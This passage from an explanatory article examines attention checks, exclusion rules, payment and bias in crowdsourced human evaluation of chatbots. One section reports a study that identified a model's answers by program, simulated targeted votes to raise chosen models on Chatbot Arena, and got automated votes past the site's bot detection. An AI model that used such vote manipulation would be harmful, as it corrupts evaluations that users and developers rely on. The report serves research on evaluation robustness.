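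Careful workers also differ in how often they slip. Suppose 90% of them slip on 2% of checks and the other 10%, perhaps working on small phones, slip on 32%. The average is still 5%, but the 2016 rule now discards 4.0% of careful workers instead of 1.4%, and most of those discarded come from the group that slips more often.

The design of a check can also cause clusters of failures. Prolific notes that people may understandably miss a check that looks very similar to the questions around it. Two checks of this kind will tend to catch the same people, so the second failure is weaker evidence about the worker than the formula implies.

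A bad check can exclude more careful workers than a bad threshold. At a slip rate of 20%, which is not unusual for instructions that contradict the question, the 2016 rule would discard 18% of careful workers, and a rule that allowed no failures would discard 59%. At a slip rate of 1%, the rule that allowed no failures would discard about 4%. A strict rule is therefore reasonable if the researcher has already shown that careful people almost never fail the checks.

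Workers who have learned to spot checks may read little else and still fail too few checks for any threshold to remove them. The timing of the checks also affects how many a careless worker fails. Suppose a worker reads the first half of a session and guesses among three keys in the second. The 2016 rule would keep this worker 56% of the time if each half had two checks, and every time if all four were in the first half.

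### Adding more checks

If a worker takes n checks and is allowed up to f failures, the chance that the worker is kept is the sum of C(n, j) × pⁿ⁻ʲ × (1 − p)ʲ for every j from 0 to f. Here p is the chance of passing a single check, j is the number of failures, and C(n, j) is the number of ways to fail exactly j of the n checks.

Allowing two failures in eight checks tolerates the same proportion of failures as the 2016 rule, but it better distinguishes careful workers from careless ones. The share of random clickers who pass falls from 31% to 14% with two keys and from 11% to 2% with three, while the share of careful workers discarded falls from 1.4% to 0.6%. The share of half-readers who pass falls only from 59% to 47%. Even with sixteen checks and three failures allowed, one half-reader in six would pass.

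The main drawback of adding checks is that they take up workers' time. Four checks take up about 5% of a session of 76 screens, and sixteen would take up about a fifth. Frequent checks are also easier to recognise, and workers who recognise them can answer carefully only on those screens.

Researchers may catch more half-readers if they look at the real judgements as well. For *Towards an Automatic Turing Test* (2017), Lowe, Noseworthy and colleagues asked Mechanical Turk workers to rate replies to tweets from 1 to 5. Each worker saw 50 conversations with four replies each, plus four attention checks. Five of the conversations were the same for everybody, so the researchers could measure agreement between workers with Cohen's kappa, where 0 means chance agreement. They removed anyone who failed even one attention check or had a kappa below 0.2.

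A strict rule made more sense for Lowe and colleagues than it would have in 2016, because they collected only one rating for most replies, with no others to offset a careless one. They were also going to train a program to imitate the ratings, so it would have learned from the careless ones too.

The kappa rule is good at removing random clickers, whose expected kappa is about 0, but it probably misses many half-readers. The remaining workers had a median kappa of 0.63. If half of one worker's ratings were random, their kappa with a careful worker would fall to very roughly half of that, or 0.3, still above the cut-off. With only 20 or so shared ratings, the estimate would be noisy, so the rule would remove some half-readers by chance.

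Removing people who disagree also makes the rest look more reliable. Part of that 0.63 comes from the exclusion rule, because the researchers had already removed everyone with a very low kappa. Careful workers can also disagree with each other. In Lowe and colleagues' pilot studies, the median kappa was 0.31 when workers judged how informative a reply was and 0.05 when they judged how much background knowledge a conversation required. A cut-off of 0.2 on the second question would probably have removed most workers, including careful ones. In a study of preferences, such a cut-off would also remove people with unusual taste.

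### Rules that researchers have used

*On the statistical analysis of studies with attention checks* observes that researchers have had little statistical guidance on when they can simply exclude inattentive people. Their exclusion rules vary a lot.

A pass mark given as a percentage can be stricter than it sounds. With three checks, an 80% pass mark allows no failures. It allows one only if there are at least five checks.

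For *CounterCount*, Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues (2026) needed people to count things in pictures, such as the legs on a parrot that might have four. Candidates first had to answer at least eight questions with known answers about images, and get at least 87.5% right (seven out of eight). The researchers didn't require a perfect score because that would have wrongly rejected about a fifth of otherwise excellent annotators, who made a single mistake in eight trials.

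That fifth implies a slip rate of about 3% per image, so even on a very easy task, good workers will sometimes fail a test that allows no mistakes. Alzahrani and colleagues could forgive one mistake with little risk of passing random guessers, because each question had four options. Someone guessing at random would get at least seven out of eight right only about once in 2,600 attempts.

Workers who guess are much more likely to pass when there is only one check. Amendola, Rulli and colleagues (2026), in *Gender Disparities in StackOverflow's Community-Based Question Answering*, asked Mechanical Turk workers which of two answers to a programming question was better. Each task had ten questions, including one check, which a worker guessing at random would pass half the time. The researchers also removed anyone who chose the same answer throughout. This is a useful second rule because an honest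 worker who was equally likely to choose either answer would do that in only one task in 512.

Amendola and colleagues used a weaker check, made up of questions where the Stack Overflow asker and all the study's language models agreed on the best answer. A worker who failed may have been careless, or may have read both answers properly but not known enough programming.

A lenient rule can work well after a strict entry test. In *Whose Assessment of Distress?*, Aquilina, Li and Lin (2026) asked people to judge whether Reddit posters were in distress. They put three instructed checks among every 30 posts and excluded anyone who failed two. Someone choosing at random among the three severity labels would pass these checks 26% of the time. But workers first had to label ten practice posts, and those who disagreed with the reference labels on more than three could not continue. Counting only the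 severity labels, someone choosing at random would pass the practice round about 2% of the time, and both stages about once in 200 attempts.

*Human Reviewers' Attitudes Toward LLM-generated Security Patches* (2026) asked participants eight factual questions about the code they had reviewed, such as the name of a newly added method, and excluded anyone who failed at least five. This rule removed 26 of 119 participants, even though it looks very lenient. A careful person who gets 5% of such questions wrong would almost never fail five out of eight, so either many participants weren't trying or the questions were harder than the researchers thought.

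In *ConVAWG*, Lyu, Tan and colleagues (2026) planned to exclude annotators who failed more than two checks, but did not report how many checks there were. Each check told the annotator to flag a particular message in a dialogue, which is nearly impossible to do by accident. If the six annotators split the work evenly, each rated about 42 long scenarios. With one check per scenario, a careful annotator who slips on 5% of checks would have a 35% chance of being excluded. With only four checks, the chance would be 0.05%.

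The table below puts these rules on a common scale. The last two columns are calculated from the number of checks and failures, not reported by the researchers. The calculations exclude entry tests and rules about agreement or repeated answers.

| Study | Checks | Failures that remove a worker | Chance of keeping someone who passes each check half the time | Chance of discarding someone who slips 5% of the time |
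|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serban and colleagues (2016) | 4 | 2 | 31% | 1.4% |
| Lowe and colleagues (2017) | 4 | 1, or kappa below 0.2 | 6% | 18.5% |
| Amendola and colleagues (2026) | 1 per ten-question task | 1, or the same answer throughout | 50% | 5% |
| Aquilina and colleagues (2026) | 3 | 2 | 50% | 0.7% |
| Alzahrani and colleagues (2026) | 8, as an entry test | 2 | 3.5% | 6% |
| Lyu and colleagues (2026) | Not stated | 3 | Unknown | Unknown |
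| *Human Reviewers' Attitudes Toward LLM-generated Security Patches* (2026) | 8 | 5 | 64% | Under 0.01% |

The even chance of passing is too high for some of these studies, particularly those that asked for a specific fact or offered more than two options. Still, the rules clearly risk different mistakes. Lowe's rule would exclude many careful workers, while Amendola and Aquilina relied on other measures to stop random clickers.

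Some researchers set a minimum level of agreement with experts instead. *Personalization and Evaluation of Conversational Information Access* (2026) hid test items with expert-verified answers among the dialogues and excluded workers who agreed with the experts on fewer than 30% of these items. How strict this is depends on the number of options. A worker choosing at random between two replies would agree with the experts half the time, so a 30% threshold would be nearly useless there.

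### Excluding data and refusing payment

Researchers should need stronger evidence to refuse to pay a worker than to exclude their data, because wrongly excluding a careful worker's data only makes the study slightly smaller, while wrongly refusing payment means the worker loses the money for work they did.

Prolific has a separate rule for rejection. In a study of five minutes or longer, a researcher can reject a participant's work only if the participant fails at least two attention checks. In a shorter study, one failure is enough. Failed comprehension checks never count toward rejection.

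The 2016 rule also requires two failures, and 76 comparisons would surely take more than five minutes. But Prolific accepts only two kinds of attention check. One tells people explicitly how to answer, and the other asks them to agree or disagree with a nonsensical statement on a scale with no neutral option. A pair of replies in which one is absurd is neither of these. On a literal reading of Prolific's rules, a researcher who repeated the 2016 study there could exclude people for failing two absurd pairs but would still have to pay them.

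Prolific's minimum for rejecting a worker is a fixed number of failed checks, so careful workers are more likely to reach it as the researcher adds checks. If a careful worker slips on 5% of checks, the chance of failing at least two is 1.4% with four checks and 26% with twenty. A researcher who uses many checks should require more failures before rejecting a worker than Prolific does.

A rejected participant loses the payment and also gets a lower score on the platform, which could keep them out of later studies, according to Prolific's *How do I reject or return a submission?*. Prolific therefore limits, by default, how many submissions a researcher can reject. Prolific's *Who should I reject?* says a researcher may exclude people who score below a threshold the researcher has set, but must still pay them. When someone has clearly made an effort but the data are poor, Prolific suggests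 approving the work and leaving it out of the analysis.

Exclusion rules remove some careful workers, which is a reason to pay people even when the researcher drops their data. In the earlier pool of 20 random clickers and 80 careful workers, about 6% of those removed by the 2016 rule are careful if the clickers use three keys. If the researcher forgives no failures, the figure is 43%. Withholding payment under that stricter rule would penalize about three careful workers for every four random clickers.

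Paying everyone rewards random clicking, and in this pool it would mean paying for 15 to 19 useless sessions in every hundred. A researcher can reduce this cost by testing people early and stopping the session of anyone who fails. Aquilina and colleagues paid people for the posts they had completed before a check for AI use ended their session.

Northeastern University's *Guidance Preventing Bots and Fraudulent Responses in Online Studies* (2026) describes wrongly withholding payment from a real participant as an ethical harm and a possible source of valid complaints. It tells researchers to follow the payment conditions in their consent form. The University of Pittsburgh asks researchers to say in the consent form or introduction when they will reject someone, for example for failing attention checks. Stating this in advance seems the least a researcher should do, since workers otherwise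 can't know what they risk by accepting the job.

### Fixing the rule before seeing the data

A researcher who chooses the threshold after seeing the results can unintentionally choose one that favours a particular result. VHRED beat the LSTM baseline by 5.1 points in long contexts, based on about 1,300 judgements, or roughly 17 sessions. Suppose one worker had failed two checks and, in 78 comparisons, preferred the LSTM's reply 45 times and VHRED's 20 times. Removing this worker would raise VHRED's margin to about 7.5 points. If the worker's preferences were reversed, removing them would lower the margin to about 3.4 points.

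Choosing an exclusion rule after seeing the results can be a problem even when the researcher is honest, because it is easy to believe that a worker who disliked your new system wasn't paying attention. Serban and colleagues stated their rule but not when they chose it, so a reader can't tell whether they had seen the results first.

The usual remedy is preregistration, which means filing a dated plan before collecting the data. The plan should specify the number of checks, how many failures remove a worker, and whether choosing neither reply counts as a failure. It should also specify how to handle unfinished sessions and workers who always press the same key. Researchers can run a small pilot to estimate how often careful people fail the checks, then set the rule and leave the pilot data out of the main results.

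A preregistered exclusion rule can still be too lenient. The first study in *Inverse planning of social interactions in relationships* (2026) planned to exclude participants only if they failed an attention check and also got all three memory questions wrong. None of the 481 participants met both conditions. Someone with an even chance of passing each of the four items would have avoided exclusion 94% of the time, so the rule could hardly have removed anybody.

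The researchers kept all 481 people and tightened the rule for later studies. They required participants to pass the attention check and answer at least one memory question correctly, which removed 10 of 1,083. This is a sensible way to correct a weak rule, because changing it only for later studies could not improve the first study's results.

A rule that turns out to remove too many people is a harder case. In *Can Conversational AI loosen Us-Versus-Them Boundaries?* (2026), participants talked to a chatbot that emphasised a shared American identity, a dual identity or separate identities. The researchers had planned to exclude anyone who later misidentified what the chatbot had talked about. But 30.4% of people in the shared-identity group said it had talked about dual identity, apparently because the two messages were hard to tell apart.

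After checking that the chatbot had followed its instructions, the researchers accepted either answer from that group. They disclosed the change and gave a plausible reason for it, and the original check seems badly designed. However, they also wanted to preserve statistical power, and they relaxed the rule for only one of the groups they were comparing. Readers would also need the results under the original rule to know how much the change mattered.

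*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) is an example of reporting results with and without suspect participants. Its preregistered rule excluded anyone who failed any attention or bot check, which left 165 people. The researchers later became concerned about participants who had answered "Yes" to all 20 texts or "No" to all 20. They kept these people in the main analysis, then repeated it without them. One of the main estimates, which measured how much disagreement among people rose with disagreement among language models, changed only from 0.339 to 0.343.

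## What discarding workers does to the result

Random clicking favours neither chatbot, but careless workers who all use the same shortcut can change which one wins. Discarding workers can also distort the result, because an exclusion rule may remove careful people whose preferences differ from the majority's.

### Random clicking

Suppose careful workers prefer chatbot A's reply in a share W of comparisons and chatbot B's in a share L, and a share e of all judgements comes from random clickers who use all three keys equally. With shuffled reply order, the clickers give each chatbot e/3 of all judgements. A's observed share of wins is then (1 − e)W + e/3, and its share of losses is (1 − e)L + e/3. The difference is (1 − e)(W − L), so on average the clickers multiply the gap by 1 − e without changing which chatbot is ahead.

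For example, careful workers might give a chatbot 45% wins, 30% losses and 25% ties. If a fifth of all judgements are instead random and spread evenly over the three options, the result becomes 42.7% wins, 30.7% losses and 26.7% ties, and the gap between wins and losses falls from 15 points to 12. If the random judgements are split evenly between A and B, with no ties, the result is 46% wins, 34% losses and 20% ties. The gap is again 12 points, but the share of ties falls instead of rising.

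For a researcher who only wants to know which chatbot is better, random clickers mostly reduce precision. If they shrink the gap by a fifth, the researcher needs about 1.56 times as many judgements (1/0.8²) to be equally sure of the answer. Removing every random clicker, and nobody else, would help about as much as keeping everyone and collecting 25% more judgements, which the researcher could simply buy.

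The size of a gap between two models is less trustworthy than its direction. VHRED beat the TF-IDF baseline by 33.7 points on short contexts and 36.2 on long ones. If the long-context workers were all careful, random clicking in 7% of the short-context judgements would be enough to produce that 2.5-point difference.

The formula describes an average, so chance can still reorder systems with similar scores. Zhao, Rush and Goyal (2024), in *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots*, tested this on 55,000 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two anonymous models. They treated the original votes as correct, replaced some with random ones and recalculated the ranking of 64 models. With 10% random votes, Llama-2-13b rose from 39th to 34th, Mistral-7b fell from 36th to 41st, and Llama-2-7b stayed 21st.

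These changes in rank look like noise. With 5% random votes, Llama-2-13b had fallen two places, so more random voting did not push it steadily in one direction. The three models together appeared in less than 10% of the comparisons, so each had few votes to separate it from its neighbours. Random votes are much less likely to change the order in a study of two chatbots with a 15-point gap.

### Shortcuts and deliberate votes

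Suppose some workers always choose the longer reply. Careful workers prefer the first chatbot by 15 points, but the second chatbot writes the longer reply in 80% of pairs, so the workers who choose by length prefer it by 60 points. If they make up a fifth of all workers, the overall gap is 0.8 × 15 − 0.2 × 60 = 0. If they make up more than that, the second chatbot wins. Shuffling the replies doesn't help, because these workers choose the longer reply in either position. They will also pass any attention check whose right answer is the longer reply.

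Careless survey answers can lean strongly one way. *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls* (Mercer, 2026) analysed a Pew Research Center survey of 11,114 US adults from November 2024, shortly after the presidential election. Respondents who gave nonsensical or otherwise problematic written answers reported voting for Trump over Harris by 29 points. The survey randomised the order of the candidates, so a habit of picking the first name would not explain this margin. Mercer suggests that many careless respondents choose whoever won, which would also explain why those in an earlier survey favoured Biden by 34 to 51 points when asked about 2020.

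Even fewer workers can change the result if they deliberately vote against one chatbot. If careful workers prefer one chatbot by a gap G and a share d of all workers always vote for the other, the gap becomes (1 − d)G − d, which is negative once d exceeds G/(1 + G). Reversing a 15-point gap takes about 13% of workers. Reversing VHRED's 5.1-point win over the LSTM baseline takes about 5%, which is less than one of the roughly 17 sessions in that comparison.

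The workers in 2016 had no obvious reason to do this, but a company that wants its model to do well on a public leaderboard does. Zhao and colleagues wrote a program that recognised 91% of Llama-2-7b's answers and wrongly attributed about 12% of other models' answers to it. They then simulated votes for a chosen model. When these made up 10% of all votes, Llama-2-7b rose from 21st to 17th and Mistral-7b from 36th to 29th. They also submitted 100 automated votes to the live website despite its bot detection, choosing a tie each time to avoid distorting the results.

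### When exclusion changes who counts

Exclusion can reverse a result even when every worker is careful. Suppose 70 workers prefer the first chatbot by 10 points and 30 prefer the second by 30 points. Averaged across all the workers, the second chatbot wins by 2 points. If a badly designed check removes half of the smaller group and nobody else, the first chatbot wins by 2.9 points. Collecting more judgements under the same rule would not correct the error, and it would make the researcher more confident in the wrong result.

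Mercer compared three ways of screening the same 11,114 people. The first used four questions about impossible experiences, including one about an invented social network called Fizzypress, and anyone who said yes to at least one failed. The second was Sentry, CloudResearch's automated prescreening system, which combines a few questions with checks for signs of fraud such as duplicate internet addresses. The third kept only people who gave a name and address that matched a commercial file of registered voters.

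| Screening | Respondents removed | Said yes to at least 10 of 15 questions | Gave a problematic written answer | Average advantage of the answer listed first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 7% | 12% | 7 points |
| Trap questions | 18% | 1% | 7% | 3 points |
| Prescreening | 48% | 2% | 5% | 4 points |
| Voter-file matching | 64% | 12% | About 12% | 9 points |

Trap questions and prescreening both improved the data, although some of the improvement was automatic. Removing people who say yes to trap questions necessarily reduces the number who say yes to everything, and Sentry itself checks written answers. The drop in the first answer's advantage is better evidence of improvement, because neither method screened people for that. Prescreening removed more than twice as many people as the trap questions for roughly the same benefit, so it probably removed many good respondents too. Pew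 can't say how many, because it had no independent way to tell who was genuine.

Voter-file matching made the data worse. About half the respondents declined to give their contact details, and they were unusually careful. Only 3% of them said yes to 10 or more questions, compared with 12% of those who gave their details. Some bogus respondents also gave details that matched a real voter. A researcher who requires chatbot judges to prove their identity could likewise lose careful people who value their privacy.

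Screening improved the data but made the election estimate less accurate. Before screening, Trump and Harris were tied at 48%, which was right for Harris and 2 points too low for Trump. Harris led by 3 points with trap questions, by 6 with prescreening and by 7 with voter-file matching. The sample apparently contained too many genuine Harris voters, and the bogus Trump voters had been offsetting them. A researcher who judged the screening by the election estimate would have kept the bogus respondents.

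The first two methods also removed some groups much more often than others. Trap questions flagged people who said they were Hispanic 22 percentage points more often than non-Hispanic White respondents, and prescreening flagged them 19 points more often. Both methods were especially likely to flag people who said they were 18 to 29. They also flagged men more often than women, by 9 points for trap questions and 6 for prescreening. With voter-file matching, the gap between Hispanic and White respondents was only 6 points.

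Mercer explains that insincere respondents tend to claim to be young or Hispanic, though many probably aren't. Researchers want more people from these groups, so claiming to belong to one can qualify a respondent for more surveys. Surveys also often ask a yes/no question about Hispanic origin, and someone who says yes to everything will say yes to it and to the trap questions.

This explanation is plausible, but the checks may also have removed some genuine young or Hispanic respondents. A similar pattern among chatbot judges wouldn't by itself show that the group is careless or that the check is unfair. It would help to verify judges' claims about themselves separately where possible, for example by asking those who say they speak Spanish a simple question in Spanish.

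### Checks in English

A check written in formal English could remove people well qualified to judge replies in a dialect or another language. Someone who grew up with the slang in a tweet may understand it better than the researcher but still misread a long instruction. Losing even a few such workers could matter. *When the Majority is Wrong* (2023) cites research that found typical annotation pools have too few Black annotators, and that people were less likely to call text in African-American English offensive if they knew it was in that dialect.

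There is little direct evidence on how often English checks remove such people, but one large project shows how it could happen. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) describes Community Alignment, a dataset of 233,319 comparisons of chatbot responses. The 3,603 annotators lived in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India and judged responses in English, French, Italian, Portuguese or Hindi. But they all received the instructions in English, and the company that recruited them screened for some proficiency in the language. They also had to explain their choices in English so that the company's staff could check the explanations.

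During the main phase, the project removed annotators who repeatedly gave poor explanations. An annotator who judged French responses well could therefore be removed for explaining the choice badly in English. Zhang, Milli and colleagues warn that the preferences may not represent regions or populations where people don't speak English, and that the language requirement may have made it harder to recruit people with less education. Many annotators over 55 also struggled with the software and needed help by video call.

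The project's attention test depended much less on English. One response answered the user's request, while the others were about things like a Mediterranean cruise or a recipe. The test works in any language if the researcher writes it in the language the worker is judging. Workers could also explain their choices in their own language, for the researcher to translate afterwards.

### Removing workers who disagree

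Some researchers remove workers who disagree with the others, as Lowe and colleagues did with their kappa rule. This inflates the reported agreement and can erase a real minority preference. Suppose that, of ten careful workers, seven consistently prefer detailed replies and three prefer brief ones. Two workers picked at random agree 53% of the time. Removing the three who prefer brief replies raises agreement to 100%, but it also changes a 70–30 result to 100–0.

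In *Leaving, Staying, or Living There?*, Yu, Xiao and colleagues (2026) had about 2,500 Mechanical Turk workers estimate from a tweet how long its writer would stay in a city. For each batch, they gave every worker a competence score, then repeatedly removed the lowest-scoring worker and recalculated Krippendorff's alpha until it reached 0.6. The final alpha averaged 0.68, but the procedure could not have stopped below 0.6. They discarded about 30% of the Mechanical Turk annotations, citing failed sanity checks and random clicking.

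High agreement did not make the answers reliable. Yu and colleagues also had language models label the tweets, and dropped the two that agreed least with the others. After both groups had been filtered for agreement, the workers' answer matched the models' for only 36% of tweets, so at least one group must have been wrong very often.

Selecting the workers who agree most has a similar effect. *ComPO* (2024) hired four Prolific participants to judge each batch of ten examples and added up to two more when agreement was very low. If more than three took part, it kept three, based on how well they agreed. When five people answer a single two-way question, at least three will always agree, even if they all answer at random. Using ten examples makes chance agreement less likely, but the final agreement will still be too high.

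Agreement rules are especially likely to remove careful workers when the question is a matter of opinion. Zhao and colleagues recruited four computer science students who cared about language research, gave them unlimited time and let them ask for clarification. The students rated answers to open-ended questions, such as how to improve the education system, on five qualities such as organisation and reasoning. Their agreement, corrected for chance, was below 0.2 in 18 of 20 comparisons, and below zero in five of those. A rule requiring agreement of at least 0.2 could have removed most of these committed judges.

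Workers can look unreliable because they got difficult examples. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* found that when trained human coders disagreed about a text, crowd workers and language models were also more likely to disagree about it. In a study like the 2016 one, where each HIT has its own comparisons, a worker whose HIT has many close pairs will tend to agree less with other workers.

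Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Quality and Variation*, tested how well agreement rules find careless people, using two datasets that had kept the answers of known spammers. In one, 123 people, including 19 spammers, judged 350 items for harmful language. In the other, 207 Mechanical Turk workers, including 40 spammers, answered 16 opinion questions. The researchers ranked everyone by three measures, including average kappa, and removed those with the lowest scores.

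On the opinion survey, none of the measures classified people more accurately than a rule that removed nobody. On the harmful-language data, removing only the few per cent of people with the lowest average kappa helped a little. Once a rule removed more than about 5% of people, the average answers generally moved away from those of the genuine participants. The evidence covers only two datasets, and some people labelled as spammers may have been honest, but it is still a good reason not to remove 30% of workers for disagreeing.

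Most spammers in these datasets answered much like everyone else, and the ones who stood out tended to repeat the same answer. When Fleisig and colleagues added simulated spammers, average kappa detected the random ones fairly well but missed those who always gave the most common answer. In a pairwise comparison with shuffled replies, pressing A every time produces low agreement, so kappa would detect it. Always choosing the longer reply is harder to detect because many careful workers will choose it too.

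It is safer to measure agreement on a question with a clear answer. In *A Large-scale Dataset for Argument Quality Ranking* (2019), workers judged how good an argument was and whether it was for or against a proposal. Average kappa was 0.83 for the side the argument took and 0.12 for its quality. The workers could read the arguments but disagreed about which were good. This is another reason to check chatbot judges with factual questions about the conversation.

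### Weighting workers

Researchers can also keep every worker and give some more weight than others. Dawid and Skene published the classic method in 1979. It begins with a rough guess at the right answers, such as the majority vote, and estimates how often each worker makes each kind of error. It then uses those error rates to improve the guess, and repeats both steps until the estimates settle.

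Suppose the method estimates that one worker is right 90% of the time and two others are each right 60% of the time. On a pair with no tie option, the first worker chooses A and the other two choose B. Assume A and B were equally likely to be better before the votes. The relative support is then 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.144 for A and 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.036 for B. The probability that A is better is therefore 0.144/(0.144 + 0.036), or 80%, although B won the majority vote.

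MACE, which Yu and colleagues used for their competence scores, is a related method that models spamming directly. As Fleisig and colleagues explain, it assumes that on each item a worker either gives the right answer or is spamming. A spammer picks from a personal pattern, such as A nearly every time, which MACE estimates from the data. A's from such a worker get very little weight, but a rare B can get a lot. In the harmful-language data, MACE found every simulated spammer who always gave the same answer, but on the opinion survey it did worse than removing nobody. Most answers there clustered around the same value, so a spammer who always gave that value looked competent.

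Both methods assume that each item has a right answer, so they suit questions of accuracy much better than questions of taste. In the example of seven workers who like detail and three who like brevity, they would treat the three as error-prone and give their votes little weight. *NUTMEG* (2025) tries to avoid this by estimating separate answers for different groups of workers. In simulations where the minority supplied a quarter as much data as the majority, it recovered most of the minority's answers, though less accurately than the majority's. However, the researcher has to know which groups matter, and a taste for short replies may not match any demographic group. For an ordinary preference study, it seems better to give every attentive worker an equal vote.

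### Results with and without exclusions

A researcher can check how much an exclusion rule matters by putting the removed workers back. Suppose one chatbot leads by 15 points after exclusions, and the removed workers supplied a fifth of all judgements. If they were clicking at random, then by the dilution formula, putting them back should reduce the gap to about 12 points. If it falls to 5 instead, the removed workers must have preferred the other chatbot by 35 points. They may have shared a shortcut or a real preference, and the researcher should read some of their judgements before deciding which.

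Schmidt, Crisostomi and colleagues (2026) reported such a comparison in *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences*. They paid 46 people to grade documents found by search systems, to see which of two scoring methods better matched human judgement. When only one method agreed with the graders, it was the new one 72.4% of the time. Restoring the 14 reviews from the one person they had excluded changed this to 72.3%. This is only slightly reassuring, because 14 reviews could hardly have changed much when the study had 933 others.

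Their exclusion procedure is more useful as a model. A separate team decided whom to exclude, using criteria that involved neither scoring method. The attention check was an irrelevant document that both methods also scored as irrelevant, so discarding a review for failing it could not favour either method. Similarly, the absurd replies in a chatbot study should not resemble one chatbot's style more than the other's.

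When systems are close, excluding very few votes can change which one ranks first. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) searched for the smallest set of votes whose removal would change the top model on Chatbot Arena. Removing two of the 57,477 votes was enough. In both, a version of GPT-4 had lost to a model ranked below 40th. On MT-bench, which used expert judges and 80 carefully designed questions, changing the top model required removing 92 of 3,355 votes.

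This is a worst case, because an ordinary exclusion rule would be very unlikely to remove exactly those two votes. In a study of two chatbots, the worst case is easy to calculate by counting how many of the winner's votes must be removed to erase its lead. Erasing VHRED's long-context lead over the LSTM baseline would mean removing about 67 of 1,300 judgements, fewer than one worker gave in a session. Erasing its lead over TF-IDF would mean removing more than 200 of just under 600. The win over TF-IDF could survive almost any reasonable exclusion rule, but the win over the LSTM might not.

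Community Alignment removed more than 350 annotators, roughly one in ten, for failing multiple quality or performance checks. Failing two attention tests in training was enough for removal, but these tests made up only 9.4% of the training tasks and each person did ten tasks, which is about one test per person. Most people probably couldn't have failed two, so the reviews of written explanations may have accounted for many of the removals. Zhang, Milli and colleagues describe these checks in detail but don't break the removals down by country, language or reason. With that breakdown, and results that included the removed annotators, a reader could tell whether the project had mostly removed careless people or people who struggled to explain themselves in English.

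## Why workers need a way to decline to choose

Even careful workers come across conversations they can't judge. Excluding those workers would throw away dozens of good judgements to get rid of a few bad ones. Serban and colleagues instead let workers decline to choose on any comparison. They argued that this was important because a worker might not understand a conversation if it involved an unfamiliar topic, slang, or a language other than English. A worker who has to choose can only guess, and the guess enters the data as a preference for one chatbot.

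Results can be quite misleading when undecided workers have to guess. On long contexts, workers preferred VHRED 47.9% of the time and the TF-IDF baseline 11.7%, with 40.3% ties. If they had been forced to choose and had split the ties evenly, the result would have been about 68% to 32%. A reader would think that workers preferred the baseline nearly a third of the time, rather than less than an eighth.

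### Conversations that are hard to judge

The sample conversations that Serban and colleagues published show how each problem can arise, although workers may not have judged these particular ones. In one, two people discuss Katie Waissel, a singer from the British *X Factor*. The second person wants a birthday tweet from her but doubts she will send one. The LSTM baseline replied "i'm sure she will. i'm sure she'll be fine." The first sentence is a reasonable answer to that doubt. A worker who has never heard of Waissel might think the conversation is about a friend who is ill, and prefer the second sentence.

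Another conversation ends with "what's poppin in toronto homie". VHRED's reply was that it was just chilling, followed by the same question, while the LSTM baseline's was only "something" and a row of exclamation marks. A worker who doesn't know that "what's poppin" means "what's going on" can't tell that VHRED's reply answers the question, but would probably choose it anyway because the other is hardly a sentence. So workers who don't understand a conversation can still have a preference, though perhaps for the wrong reason.

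A third conversation is in Dutch. One person promises to reply on Twitter the next time the other sends a text, gets a compliment in return, and says they don't quite understand the compliment. VHRED replies in broken Dutch. Someone who reads only English can't tell how broken the reply is or whether it is relevant to the conversation.

Technical conversations are even harder to judge. In one from the Ubuntu support channel, a user whose computer won't start from a new 3-terabyte drive wonders whether to reinstall GRUB, the program that loads the operating system. HRED's response was yes and included where to install it, while VHRED's was that it had no idea. HRED's response is more useful if the advice is right, but few workers could tell whether it is. Serban and colleagues left out the Ubuntu conversations for this reason. Letting workers decline would not have helped much, because most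 would have had to decline almost every time.

### Filtering conversations beforehand

A researcher can reduce the need to decline by removing conversations that workers are unlikely to understand. The 2016 study's character filter let through the Dutch conversation above because every letter in it is ASCII, the basic unaccented set. Serban and colleagues noted that the corpus also contained Spanish, which could pass the filter because people often leave out accents and the letter ñ in casual messages. The filter also removes English text that contains a pound sign (£) or spells "café" with its accent.

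The researchers removed one in 80 conversations by hand, or roughly one per session, some of them for being offensive. If they missed as many as they removed, each worker would have seen only about one such conversation, which could raise the tie rate by little more than one percentage point. Foreign languages therefore probably explain few of the ties. Slang and unfamiliar topics could explain many more, because no filter removed them.

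A program that identifies languages would catch more Dutch and Spanish, but it could also remove some kinds of English. Blodgett, Green and O'Connor (2016), in *Demographic Dialectal Variation in Social Media*, found that existing tools did worse on tweets resembling African American English than on text associated with white speakers. If a strict filter discarded conversations in that dialect as foreign, the study would provide less evidence about how well the chatbots handle it. Blodgett and her colleagues built a combined classifier that eliminated the disparity. A researcher without one can at least read a sample of what the filter removes.

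Another approach is to remove vague messages. For *ChatEval*, a tool for comparing chatbots, Sedoc, Ippolito and colleagues (2019) manually filtered out messages that were too ambiguous or too short to answer easily, then chose 200 of the rest as a standard test set. This makes judging easier, but real users send vague messages, and a chatbot that handles them well gets no credit.

### Misunderstanding without noticing

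Letting workers decline helps only if they realise they haven't understood. Even professionals whose job is to record speech accurately can misunderstand a dialect. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2019) described a test of 27 Philadelphia court reporters, who must reach 95% accuracy to be certified. About 40% of the African American English sentences they transcribed contained an error, and 67% of their attempts at paraphrase were inaccurate. Wisconsin State Public Defender's *Study shows court reporters transcribe testimony by African Americans incorrectly* (2019) reports that their overall accuracy was 82.9% and that errors changed the content in 31% of 2,241 transcriptions.

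Some of the court reporters' mistakes must have come from mishearing, which can't happen with a tweet, but workers judging tweets have trouble with the dialect too. *An Information Retrieval Approach to Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (2021) cites research showing that people unfamiliar with African American English are more likely to label it racist. Models trained on such labels can repeat the mistake. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026), a review, describes models that were trained on widely used hate-speech datasets and were up to twice as likely to label tweets in the dialect offensive.

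Some workers notice when they have trouble understanding a text. In *Mitigating Biases to Embrace Diversity* (2024), one annotator of toxic language rated their confidence at 2 out of 5 and explained that much of the African American English was hard to understand accurately. An option to decline would help such a worker. An annotator who confidently misread the same tweets would not use it, so the number of times workers decline will understate how often they misunderstand.

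### What pressing C could mean

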